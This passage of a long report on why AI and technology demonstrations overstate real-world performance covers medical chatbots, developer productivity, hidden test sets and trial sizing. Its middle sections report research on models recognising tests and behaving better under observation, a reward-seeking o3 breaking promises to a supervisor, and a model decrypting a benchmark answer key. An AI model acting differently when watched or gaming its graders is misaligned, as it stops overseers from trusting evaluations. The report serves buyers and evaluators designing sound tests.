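The two models ranked in the same order on the private test as in the freelance work, and in the opposite order on the public test, but one pair of models proves very little. Mercor also has an interest in showing that private tests are worth paying for. Its new tasks may be harder, which would explain a fall in every score without any tuning, but harder tasks alone wouldn't explain why Fable's score fell half as much as the others.

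Some researchers want to replace the single score with a measure that transfers better from tests to use. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare a benchmark score to being told that a high jumper cleared 85% of attempts, which is no help in predicting the next jump without the heights of the bars. They rated how much each benchmark question demands of 18 abilities, such as memory and planning, on a scale from 0 to 5, and estimated the level at which a model starts to fail. They then asked 410 employees in six fields which abilities their work relies on, and matched the answers to the models' estimated levels.

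The idea is attractive because a buyer could learn where a model will fail as well as how often. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker model whose failures follow a pattern can be easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, since staff know which work to check. That seems right for a hospital or a bank. However, they checked their method for estimating abilities on simulated systems, not against results in real workplaces. The employees' answers also give only the relative importance of each ability. The resulting scores can suggest which tasks to try first but not whether a model is good enough at any of them, and the researchers say the method does not replace a pilot.

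### Why the two numbers may differ for other reasons

A supplier's figure and a buyer's can differ because their patients differ, even if the supplier's figure isn't inflated. AUROC averages over pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without, and some pairs are much easier to rank than others. Suppose a program ranks the sepsis patient higher in 95% of comparisons with patients who are plainly recovering, but in only 60% of comparisons with patients seriously ill from another cause. In a hospital where 80% of the patients without sepsis are recovering, its AUROC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 0.88. In a referral hospital where only 20% are, it is 0.67. The first hospital's result doesn't predict the second's, even though both measured the same program honestly. A buyer could anticipate the difference by asking who the supplier's patients were.

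Version changes can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. For example, the rise from 0.63 to 0.82 or more between the two sepsis models reflects both a better program and a different test. Language models change so often that a careful six-month hospital trial could end after the supplier had already replaced the model being tested.

Selective publication can also widen the apparent gap, as it can in the auditors' reports on weapons. Hospitals have more reason to publish when a supplier's figure proves wrong, and suppliers prefer to publish results from their best sites. The sepsis evidence is fairly well protected against selective publication by hospitals, because one of the three pooled studies covered nine hospital systems and its researchers supplied the result for each, including the unremarkable ones.

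Epoch's exercise has a milder version of this problem. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test and Epoch began to automate part of the step in its daily work. Dropping the task was a sensible way to keep the test difficult, but the score now excludes the one task on which a good trial result led directly to real use.

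## Controlled experiments: the same AI under test conditions and realistic ones

When a hospital gets a worse result than Epic did, the patients, the software version and the scoring method may all differ. Experimenters can keep the AI the same and change one condition at a time. They have varied who operates the system and whether the model detects that it is being tested.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

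*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

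Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK read up to two scenarios each, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also put the scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per scenario.

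On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. A health service that bought one of these chatbots because of its solo results would have helped its patients no more than a web search would.

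The transcripts show where the information was lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Relevant conditions in each participant's answer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |

The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out something important. Only seven of those 16 participants added more symptoms later. Participants also did little better than if they had picked at random from the conditions the chatbots suggested. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants then listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct.

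Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two participants sent very similar messages about symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the second participant had mentioned a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine.

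In the table, Llama 3 did best alone, Command R+ did best in conversation, and GPT-4o's users gave the best answers. The margins of error overlap for most comparisons, so the three models may have been about equally useful. But the solo results gave a buyer no good reason to expect Llama 3's users to do best.

Tests without human users did not reveal the problem either. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, about the same medical conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. They also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users did, and they did well on different scenarios.

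*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) attributes the gap to tests that start with a case someone has already described. Doctors normally get much of that description by questioning the patient. The paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 cases. A sales demonstration skips this questioning if the supplier's employee types in a tidy summary of the symptoms.

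Part of the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, and a model that lists five conditions is more likely to include one than a person who lists one or two. The scoring doesn't explain why the control group did better, since its members answered the same question in the same form. More expert users wouldn't necessarily close the gap either. The researchers cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

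### Experienced programmers and laboratory novices

People can also misjudge how much a tool is helping them. In a study for the research group METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers. The programmers completed 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had worked for five years on average. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

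Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

Those tools are long out of date, but the mistaken impression still matters to any buyer that plans to judge a trial by asking staff how it went.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Neither result rules out zero effect. METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One programmer finished none of their assigned no-AI tasks. METR had also cut the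 pay from $150 an hour to $50.

Newer tools also made it harder to measure the time spent on each task, because programmers could leave an AI agent working on one task while they did another. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates a speedup of 5 to 25% depending on the context, using some assumptions that deliberately favour a large effect.

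The choice of jobs can also bias a buyer's own trial. If staff choose which jobs to give the new tool, they will probably choose ones that suit it, and the trial will overstate the benefit across all their work. In METR's experiment, the programmers kept the most suitable jobs out of the comparison, which biased the result towards understating the benefit.

Faster programmers don't necessarily make a faster company, since somebody has to review the extra code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual gains had persisted, but review time and bugs per developer had grown several times faster than the gains. The data didn't come from a randomised trial, and the time saved may still outweigh a bug rate that triples from a low level. But a demonstration with one programmer can't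 show the increase in either review time or bugs.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They were randomly assigned to have either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The models had done very well on biology benchmarks, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. So few people finished that the trial can't exclude a fairly large effect in either direction.

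### How well models recognise tests

Only the people changed in these trials, but a model's behaviour may also change if it recognises a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are different. A model can recognise a test without saying so or acting on it.

Researchers can measure whether models recognise tests by asking them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance. The models' AUROC, a measure also used to evaluate hospitals' sepsis programs, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest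 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones. An earlier study that the researchers built on, from 2025, found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 when the AI was working as an agent.

These figures are probably close to an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question unless asked. The answers also depend on the question's wording. GPT-5.4 labelled most records from GDPval, the benchmark of professional tasks, as tests when asked where the exchange came from, but hardly any when asked about the motive for it.

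Researchers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and count how often it mentions a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of 10 to 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in audits of its behaviour, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which looks for models that exploit loopholes, found extremely low rates. These counts miss any case where a model recognises a test but doesn't write that down.

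The third method examines the model's internal signals. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that a simple statistical classifier could use these signals to distinguish tests from real use in Llama 3.3. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found such a signal in all six models they examined. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the strength of the signal barely predicted which answers contained one. A buyer who finds no mention of a test in a model's reasoning therefore learns little about whether the model recognised one.

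This has already affected professional testing. Bengio and colleagues list it among the reasons safety testing before deployment has become harder. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model's output so often identified the situation as a test.

### How much behaviour changes

Recognition only distorts a demonstration if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a model recognises a share *t* of test tasks and mistakes a share *f* of real tasks for tests. It behaves properly at a rate *g* when it takes a task for a test and at a rate *h* when it doesn't. If the tasks are otherwise alike, the overstatement is:

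*o* = (*t* − *f*) × (*g* − *h*)

Suppose Alder's model recognises 80% of tests but mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests. Suppose also that it behaves properly 98% of the time when it classifies a task as a test and 90% of the time otherwise. It will score 96.4% in the demonstration and 90.8% in use. The difference is only 5.6 percentage points, but failures rise from 3.6 to 9.2 per hundred tasks. If Birch's model behaves properly 93% of the time in both settings, it will score lower than Alder's in the demonstration but do better in use.

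The overstatement is zero if either bracket is zero. For example, a model that always suspects it is being tested will behave in use as it did in the demonstration. This is somewhat plausible. When Li and colleagues showed six models records of real coding sessions, the models labelled them as tests between 41% and 60% of the time on average, depending on which company's model had produced the session. Being asked may itself have made the models suspicious.

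Researchers can test whether models behave differently when they recognise a test by varying that recognition and keeping the task the same. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines how models' own values bias their answers, repeated an experiment with a note telling the model that the prompt was a test of its behaviour. The bias fell sharply in almost all the models compared. The same models would presumably have looked less biased to a buyer who announced a test than to the public.

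Researchers have also changed the signals inside a model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about tests of this kind, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers weakened internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised it was being tested, though weakening a feature can also have unrelated side effects.

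Detecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a model that detects a test may comply more readily with harmful requests, because no real harm seems likely to follow. A demonstration could then make the model look worse than it is.

Most of this evidence concerns conduct, such as honesty and refusing harmful requests. There is less evidence that models score higher on tests of skill when they recognise that they are being tested. Heidari and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 answering 1,266 hard research questions. On two of them it worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key, and it tried to do so on 16 more. Two stolen answers would raise its score by less than 0.2 points, so a buyer might reasonably worry more about how the model got them than about the error in its score.

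### Models that learn to please the grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A model can learn to do the job well or to do whatever the grader seems to reward. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the model's grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

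| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When honesty was part of the score, the second late copy kept its promise 91% of the time. A buyer who relied on that result would have predicted poorly how the same model behaved when it had learned that finishing mattered more. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended more to side with the grader over users or developers on programming style.

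These were mid-development versions of o3 without safety training, not the product OpenAI sold. The late version also broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any documents. In this experiment, therefore, the model misbehaved by default and became honest when it learned that honesty was rewarded. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning, but they measured it in only a few models.

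### Distortion that nobody intended

A model can recognise a test without any decision by the supplier, whereas rehearsing the tasks or picking the best run is a deliberate choice. Heidari and colleagues found the internal signal of test recognition in the Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. The signal was present even before the developers had taught the model to answer questions, and it became clearer after training on example answers, which developers use to make models helpful.

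An honest supplier may therefore not know that its product behaves better in tests. Ontario's suppliers signed statements that nobody had edited their notes, but such a statement would be true even if the model had recognised the test. A penalty for cheating would not prevent the problem either, because the supplier would not have cheated.

A supplier that rehearses usually sells a system less skilled than it looked, but if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the buyer may instead get all the skill it saw and less of the good conduct. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, warns that a model capable of deception could appear benign in tests and behave differently once deployed. Apollo has an interest in this warning because it was arguing for evaluators to have deeper access to models, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that interest.

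### Evidence that the effect is often small

Heidari and colleagues call the evidence on behaviour mixed, and several results suggest that recognising a test often makes little difference. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that models' behaviour varied with how they received a user's preferences. The difference remained when the researchers left out cases that mentioned a test, and 11 of the 15 models mentioned one in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. In *Value Leakage*, too, most models showed little or no clear sign of recognising the test until the researchers announced it.

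Models can recognise a test without saying so, which weakens these findings but does not overturn them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a harmless kind of label to their code more often in tests than in real use. After the researchers removed every mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still added the labels 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points. Because the researchers deliberately taught the models this habit, the experiment shows that silent recognition can affect behaviour, but not how often it does.

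The UK AI Security Institute tested for a more serious problem, whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage by four leading models. This is reassuring, but the models could have behaved well because they recognised the test.

Test designers can also make models less likely to recognise a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Recognition disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed instructions for the models to reflect on their own thinking. A buyer who can test a system on real work has an advantage over a laboratory that has to invent its tasks.

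### From the laboratory to a purchased product

None of these experiments followed a purchased product from its trial into use, so their effect sizes don't transfer directly to that setting. Bean and colleagues tested plain chat windows with 2024 models, on people asked to imagine having symptoms. A company selling a medical product could program it to question the patient first, which might recover much of the missing information. Newer models may also ask better questions, though the researchers warn that higher benchmark scores may not help real users. Someone who is actually ill might describe their symptoms more carefully, or panic and describe them worse.

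The way people exchange information with a product is a better guide to its risks than percentages measured on a different product. An AI medical scribe captures the whole consultation, so it doesn't depend on a patient deciding which symptoms to type. But the doctor still has to find the errors in its note, and Bean's participants were bad at a similar task, picking the correct suggestions from a list that also contained wrong ones. Doctors should be better at it, at least when they have time to read the note.

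How much it matters that an AI can recognise a test also depends on the product. A scribe that turns speech into notes has few opportunities to behave well for an examiner and badly for a doctor, and its main risk is error. An AI agent with access to a company's files and payments has many more such opportunities, and the buyer relies on it not to exceed its instructions when nobody is checking. A good result in a recognisable test is weakest as evidence of this kind of conduct.

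## Test designs that are harder to game, and the evidence for them

A buyer that runs its own trial can prevent many of these distortions, but each feature of a test prevents only some of them. Experiments and mathematics directly support a few features, while the evidence for others is mainly what went wrong when testers left them out.

### Tasks the supplier does not know in advance

In April 2021 the U.S. Army invited three suppliers to show their counter-drone systems at Yuma Proving Ground, a test range in Arizona. The systems were small drones that either snared a target drone's rotors with a net or rope or rammed the target. According to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army tests counter-drone interceptors at Yuma Proving Ground*, the suppliers had three days to set up and calibrate, followed by four days of testing. They knew they were in a demonstration but not which flight profiles or targets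 they would face.

The testers flew some targets towards a defended area and others across it, at different speeds and heights, and repeated the same flights for every supplier. They used 16 scenarios, according to the U.S. Army's *Joint counter UAS office plans future demos after strong first evaluation*. Ground radar tracked the interceptors, so the testers did not have to attach equipment that might affect how the interceptors flew. The suppliers also handed over their own position data every day, which the testers could check against the radar tracks.

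The suppliers could not rehearse the exact flights, which were kept secret. They could still practise against small drones in general, but such practice tends to improve the product. Defence Blog gives no success rates, so Yuma is a good example of the method but not evidence that its results predict performance in combat.

Secrecy may also have few drawbacks. The National Research Council's panel thought there was often no reason for operators in weapon tests to know the exact sequence of actions in advance.

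But secret tasks can still be unlike real ones. If a buyer draws tasks at random from its own past work, the trial tasks will differ from that work only by chance, and the buyer can calculate how large the difference is likely to be. A random draw also stops the buyer's staff from choosing tasks that suit a favourite supplier.

The main weakness of random draws is that they can miss rare cases. If one kind of case makes up 1% of the work, a random sample of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of containing none. The buyer can draw extra rare cases and give them less weight in the overall score, much as Ellner reweighted driving on rough ground. The answer key is usually the greatest expense, because somebody has to work out the right answer to every task.

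### Hidden test sets

Suppliers send their face recognition software to the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs it on photographs they have never seen. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) sets out the rules. NIST supplies no training images, and the software may not adapt to the photographs it processes or contact a server. If NIST detects an attempt to contact a server, it stops all of that supplier's tests and deletes the reports. The ban on contacting a server keeps the photographs secret, and it would also stop a supplier from passing the work to people, as prosecutors say Nate did.

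Suppliers are especially unlikely to have tuned their software to NIST's collection of photographs because it is large and secret, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. But results on hidden photographs predict performance only on similar photographs. The system that was best at matching mugshots missed about one correct match in 500, but it missed about one in 30 when matching kiosk pictures to visa photographs. The miss rate is likely to be even higher when police search with blurred surveillance images.

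Outsiders also can't check a hidden test set's answer key for mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a visa photograph filed under the wrong name can make a correct match look like a false one. Such mistakes matter more as the software improves, because they make up a growing share of the apparent errors.

NIST launched a broader programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Outside organisations can contribute a task and a dataset that nobody else has, and learn how leading models perform on the task. Developers submit models and learn how their models compare with others. An agency could therefore have several models tested on its own kind of work without giving its data to the developers.

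NIST (2026) describes a launch with three tests and results from one model, and plans to grow to hundreds of tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials for reading images from quantum devices, 10,000 for checking variations in human genomes and 3,000 for recognising public safety emergencies. If a model had an error rate of 5% on the genome test, the margin of error from chance alone would be only about 0.4 percentage points. The programme's measurements are well protected, but they currently cover only three narrow skills, and NIST warns in its *FAQs* that users should not expect similar results on new data and tasks.

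Many large language models run only on the supplier's computers, so the buyer has to send its hidden tasks there, a problem that NIST's face tests avoid. The buyer can ask the supplier not to keep the tasks, but writing new ones for the next competition is safer.

### How repeated entries reveal the answers

A supplier can learn about a hidden test by entering repeatedly and receiving a score each time. Suppose a test has 400 yes-or-no questions and a supplier submits 100 sets of random guesses. About half will score above 50% by luck. The supplier keeps those sets and, in its final entry, answers each question the way most of them did.

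Each lucky set is right about 52% of the time. Combining 50 of them adds up those small advantages, so the final entry should score about 61% on the test, though it would still score 50% on new questions.

Blum and Hardt (2015) analyse this attack in *The Ladder*. The false gain grows roughly with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of entries and *n* the number of questions, so a buyer that allows four times as many entries needs four times as many questions to keep the false gain from growing. NIST's face tests are well protected because they use more than a million pairs of photographs to measure missed matches and let a supplier enter only once every four months. Grother and colleagues say the limit on entries is partly meant to slow tuning to the test data.

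Test scores can be inflated without anyone intending to game the test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst following a common routine. The analyst had 10,000 records for training and 10,000 for testing, each with 10,000 measurements and a label unrelated to any of them. The analyst looked for measurements that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the test records, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

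Their remedy limits what the analyst learns from the test set. When the analyst asks for a test score, a program first compares it with the score on the training records. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ, the analyst receives the test score with some random noise added. The program gives out only a fixed number of these noisy scores. In the simulation, this prevented the false result. When the researchers made 20 of the measurements useful, the analyst could still build a good classifier. The experiment used looser settings than the mathematical proof requires, so it supports the method, but the proof's full guarantee doesn't apply to it.

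The Ladder is simpler and better suited to a competition. It gives a supplier a new score only if the entry beats that supplier's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. An entrant making random guesses soon stops learning from the scores, because each improvement makes the next one harder to reach by luck. Going from 100 to 10,000 entries can make the error ten times as large with ordinary scoring, but it raises the worst-case limit on the Ladder's error by less than a third.

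Blum and Hardt ran their attack on 4,000 hidden answers. Ordinary scoring made the final entry look much better than chance, while the Ladder kept its score close to the true value. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real entries from a contest on predicting photo quality, where competitors had done little tuning to the test, and the ranking hardly changed. They suggest that repeated entries do less harm when competitors only check whether their latest attempt is clearly better than their last.

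A supplier can weaken the Ladder by entering under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. For a single purchase, the easiest solution is to allow each supplier one scored entry and withhold all scores until everyone has finished. Limited feedback is more useful for a test that stays open to suppliers for years.

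### A fixed version, checked again at delivery

A good result is of little use if the supplier delivers a different system, as users of Meta's Llama 4 discovered. Before NIST evaluates face recognition software, it checks that its copy produces exactly the same outputs as the supplier's. This confirms that NIST is testing what the supplier sent, but the supplier may not be selling that version. Under the rules for one of NIST's fingerprint tests, an entry need not be commercially available, so a buyer still has to ask which version was tested.

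Checking for identical outputs often fails with language models because they can give different answers to the same question. The buyer could compare success rates instead, but would need about 430 tasks in the original trial and another 430 at delivery to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 95% to 90%.

Running the tested and delivered versions side by side on the same new tasks takes less staff time, because staff judge only the tasks on which the two versions disagree. For example, they might have to check only 40 of 400 tasks. The comparison misses mistakes that both versions make, but it shows whether the product has become better or worse. It works only if the supplier keeps the tested version available.

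A buyer with a permanently frozen version would miss security fixes and improvements. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, was much better than its first. Repeating the side-by-side check before each major update is more sensible than forbidding updates.

### Ordinary users and active opponents

Bean's experiment with medical chatbots gives the best evidence for testing with typical operators, because the same models did far worse when members of the public used them than when they were tested alone. Testing with a supplier's experts can also hide how much a product depends on its settings. The American Civil Liberties Union found that Amazon's face recognition system, at its default confidence threshold of 80%, matched 28 members of Congress with other people's mugshots. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for police work, according to the Federation of American Scientists.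 An Amazon engineer would presumably have chosen 99%, but a trial with ordinary police officers would have shown how many changed the default.

A buyer should also test whether people catch the system's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists warns that human checking is not enough for face recognition, because the software is often more accurate than the people checking it and tends to fail on cases that people also find hard.

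Tests with users take staff away from their work. The results can also become outdated quickly as users learn, and volunteers may be more enthusiastic about the product than their colleagues. For software, the National Research Council's panel suggested a cheaper early step: letting military units try it and report the problems they find. The Army has gone further with counter-drone systems. After a demonstration, it buys a few of those that did well and assesses them in operation before deciding whether to buy in bulk. Unmanned Airspace's *US JCO hosts latest round of C-sUAS demonstrations* calls this a "buy-try-decide" process.

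The demonstrations at Yuma have also become harder. In June 2024 the testers sent more than 40 drones towards a defended area in each session, while nine systems tried to detect and identify them, according to the U.S. Army's *Joint Counter-Small UAS Office conducts successful counter drone-swarm demonstration*. A later round added interference with radio signals. These tests are closer to war than a test with a single drone on a clear day, but targets that follow a flight plan don't adapt. An enemy would watch which drones got through and send more like them.

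Testers can imitate some of this by paying skilled people to defeat the product and letting them try again after each failure. If they succeed, they have proved that a weakness exists, but their failure is weaker evidence that the product is secure, because real attackers may have more time or better ideas. A fair comparison requires testing every supplier with the same attacks, so the buyer should use one set of attacks for ranking and a separate, open-ended exercise for finding weaknesses.

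### Scoring rules and records

The Sergeant York gun passed its operational test only after Army analysts dropped some of the battles. A buyer can prevent disputes over results like this by deciding before the trial what counts as a failure, what would exclude a trial and how it will choose between close scores. The National Research Council's panel wanted testers to report every failure and, if they removed any from the data, to document their reasons for others to review. It also recommended examining failures that occurred during invalid trials.

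Rules set in advance can still be bad. Ontario's gave accuracy little weight, and a minimum score for each essential ability would have kept the least accurate AI scribes off its list.

Averages can also hide failures in particular groups. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the top face recognition system in March 2025 produced 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The chief scientist of a leading supplier said differences between racial groups were only about 1.5-fold in practice. That figure is the supplier's own, and estimates for small groups are noisy, but an overall accuracy score would not show either difference. The rules should therefore name the groups for which the buyer will report separate results.

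A complete record of attempts prevents a supplier from presenting its best run as typical. The record should include crashes, restarts and any help from the supplier's staff. NIST keeps all its face recognition reports, but its main results page normally lists only each supplier's two most recent entries. This limit stops suppliers from displaying an old lucky score indefinitely, though it can also leave out an older version that is better than both.

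A buyer that runs the trial itself can record it on its own computers at almost no cost, but that record won't show how often the supplier practised beforehand. This gap matters less if the tasks are secret, because the supplier can't have practised on them.

### How many trials are enough

Ten successes in ten attempts look impressive, but a system that works only 74% of the time has a 5% chance of managing it. If a system's true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that equal to 5% gives the lowest success rate that the result supports with 95% confidence:

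lowest supported rate = 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If a system succeeds in all ten trials, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is 0.05<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 74%. For an interceptor that succeeded in all 16 of Yuma's scenarios, the bound would be about 83%, but only if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks it would face.

| Success rate to demonstrate with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
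|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A buyer that uses the smallest number of trials, with no failures allowed, will reject many good products. A system that works 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. Allowing a failure or two requires more trials but is fairer to good suppliers. The buyer has to choose the number of trials and permitted failures before testing starts, because a buyer that keeps testing until the result looks good will eventually accept a bad system by chance.

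The calculation also assumes that trials are independent. Ten notes from one recorded consultation provide much less information than notes from consultations with ten different patients, because they mostly measure how well a scribe handles that one recording.

Buyers can compare two suppliers' agents with fewer tasks by giving both agents the same ones, because a hard task then counts against both. If one agent handles 90% of tasks correctly and the other 85%, the buyer needs about 690 separate tasks for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With shared tasks, about 280 are enough for the same chance if both agents fail on 8% of them, the better agent alone fails on 2%, and the worse alone fails on 7%.

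Blum and Hardt used this kind of paired comparison on the top ten entries in the photo contest. Even with 8,400 test examples, only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader after correction for multiple comparisons. A buyer choosing from a close shortlist should expect ties and decide in advance whether price or something else will break them.

### Predicting suitability before a trial

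Trials of this size are expensive, and the ability profiles that Prunty and colleagues propose might be a cheaper way to narrow the field of candidates. To build the profiles, the researchers had two language models rate how much each of 19,576 questions from existing benchmarks required each of 18 abilities. They dropped two abilities because the two models' ratings differed too much, and merged the other 16 into eight because many questions required several of them together.

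For each ability, the method subtracts the level a question demands from the system's estimated level. A large positive margin makes success likely. The method combines the margins, giving more weight to weak abilities, and then estimates the system's levels from its right and wrong answers. To rate a system for a job, it averages these levels, weighting each ability by how important employees consider it.

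Suppose one system has levels of 4 for language and 2 for planning, and another has 3 for both. If language makes up 80% of the weighting for a job and planning 20%, the first system scores 3.6 and the second 3. If planning makes up 70% and language 30%, the first scores 2.6 and the second still scores 3.

The researchers checked the method on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they knew. The estimated patterns of strengths and weaknesses correlated 0.92 with the true ones. Estimates of overall level correlated 0.98 with the true levels when the systems shared one baseline setting in the formula, but only 0.12 when each had its own. The researchers used the same formula to simulate the answers and to recover the abilities, so their check shows that the calculation works if the formula is right, but doesn't test whether the formula describes real AI systems.

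The profiles rarely changed which system came out best. Among six real systems from Google and OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 kinds of work. A buyer choosing among those six could probably have picked the same one using an overall benchmark score.

The method on which the proposal builds has better evidence. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that demand ratings helped predict success on individual new questions, and that these predictions were better than those of methods without such ratings, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks. This is useful evidence about transfer from one test to another, but not from a test to a workplace.

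Profiles may be most useful for deciding what to test. The six systems were weakest at planning and at reasoning about objects and actions, so a buyer could add tasks with many dependent steps. The proposal profiled models on their own, mostly with text questions, and an agent with tools and memory may have different weaknesses.

### A plan for choosing among three agents

Suppose an agency decides 200,000 benefit claims a year and wants an AI agent to help. The agent will read the application and evidence, ask for missing documents and propose a decision, which a caseworker must approve. Three suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each offer an agent. The agency gives them the benefit rules, the format of its files and 30 practice claims, and tells them how it will score the trial. Each supplier then submits one fixed version of its agent.

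| Stage | Claims | What the agency measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 400 closed claims drawn at random, plus 200 rare or difficult ones | Serious errors |
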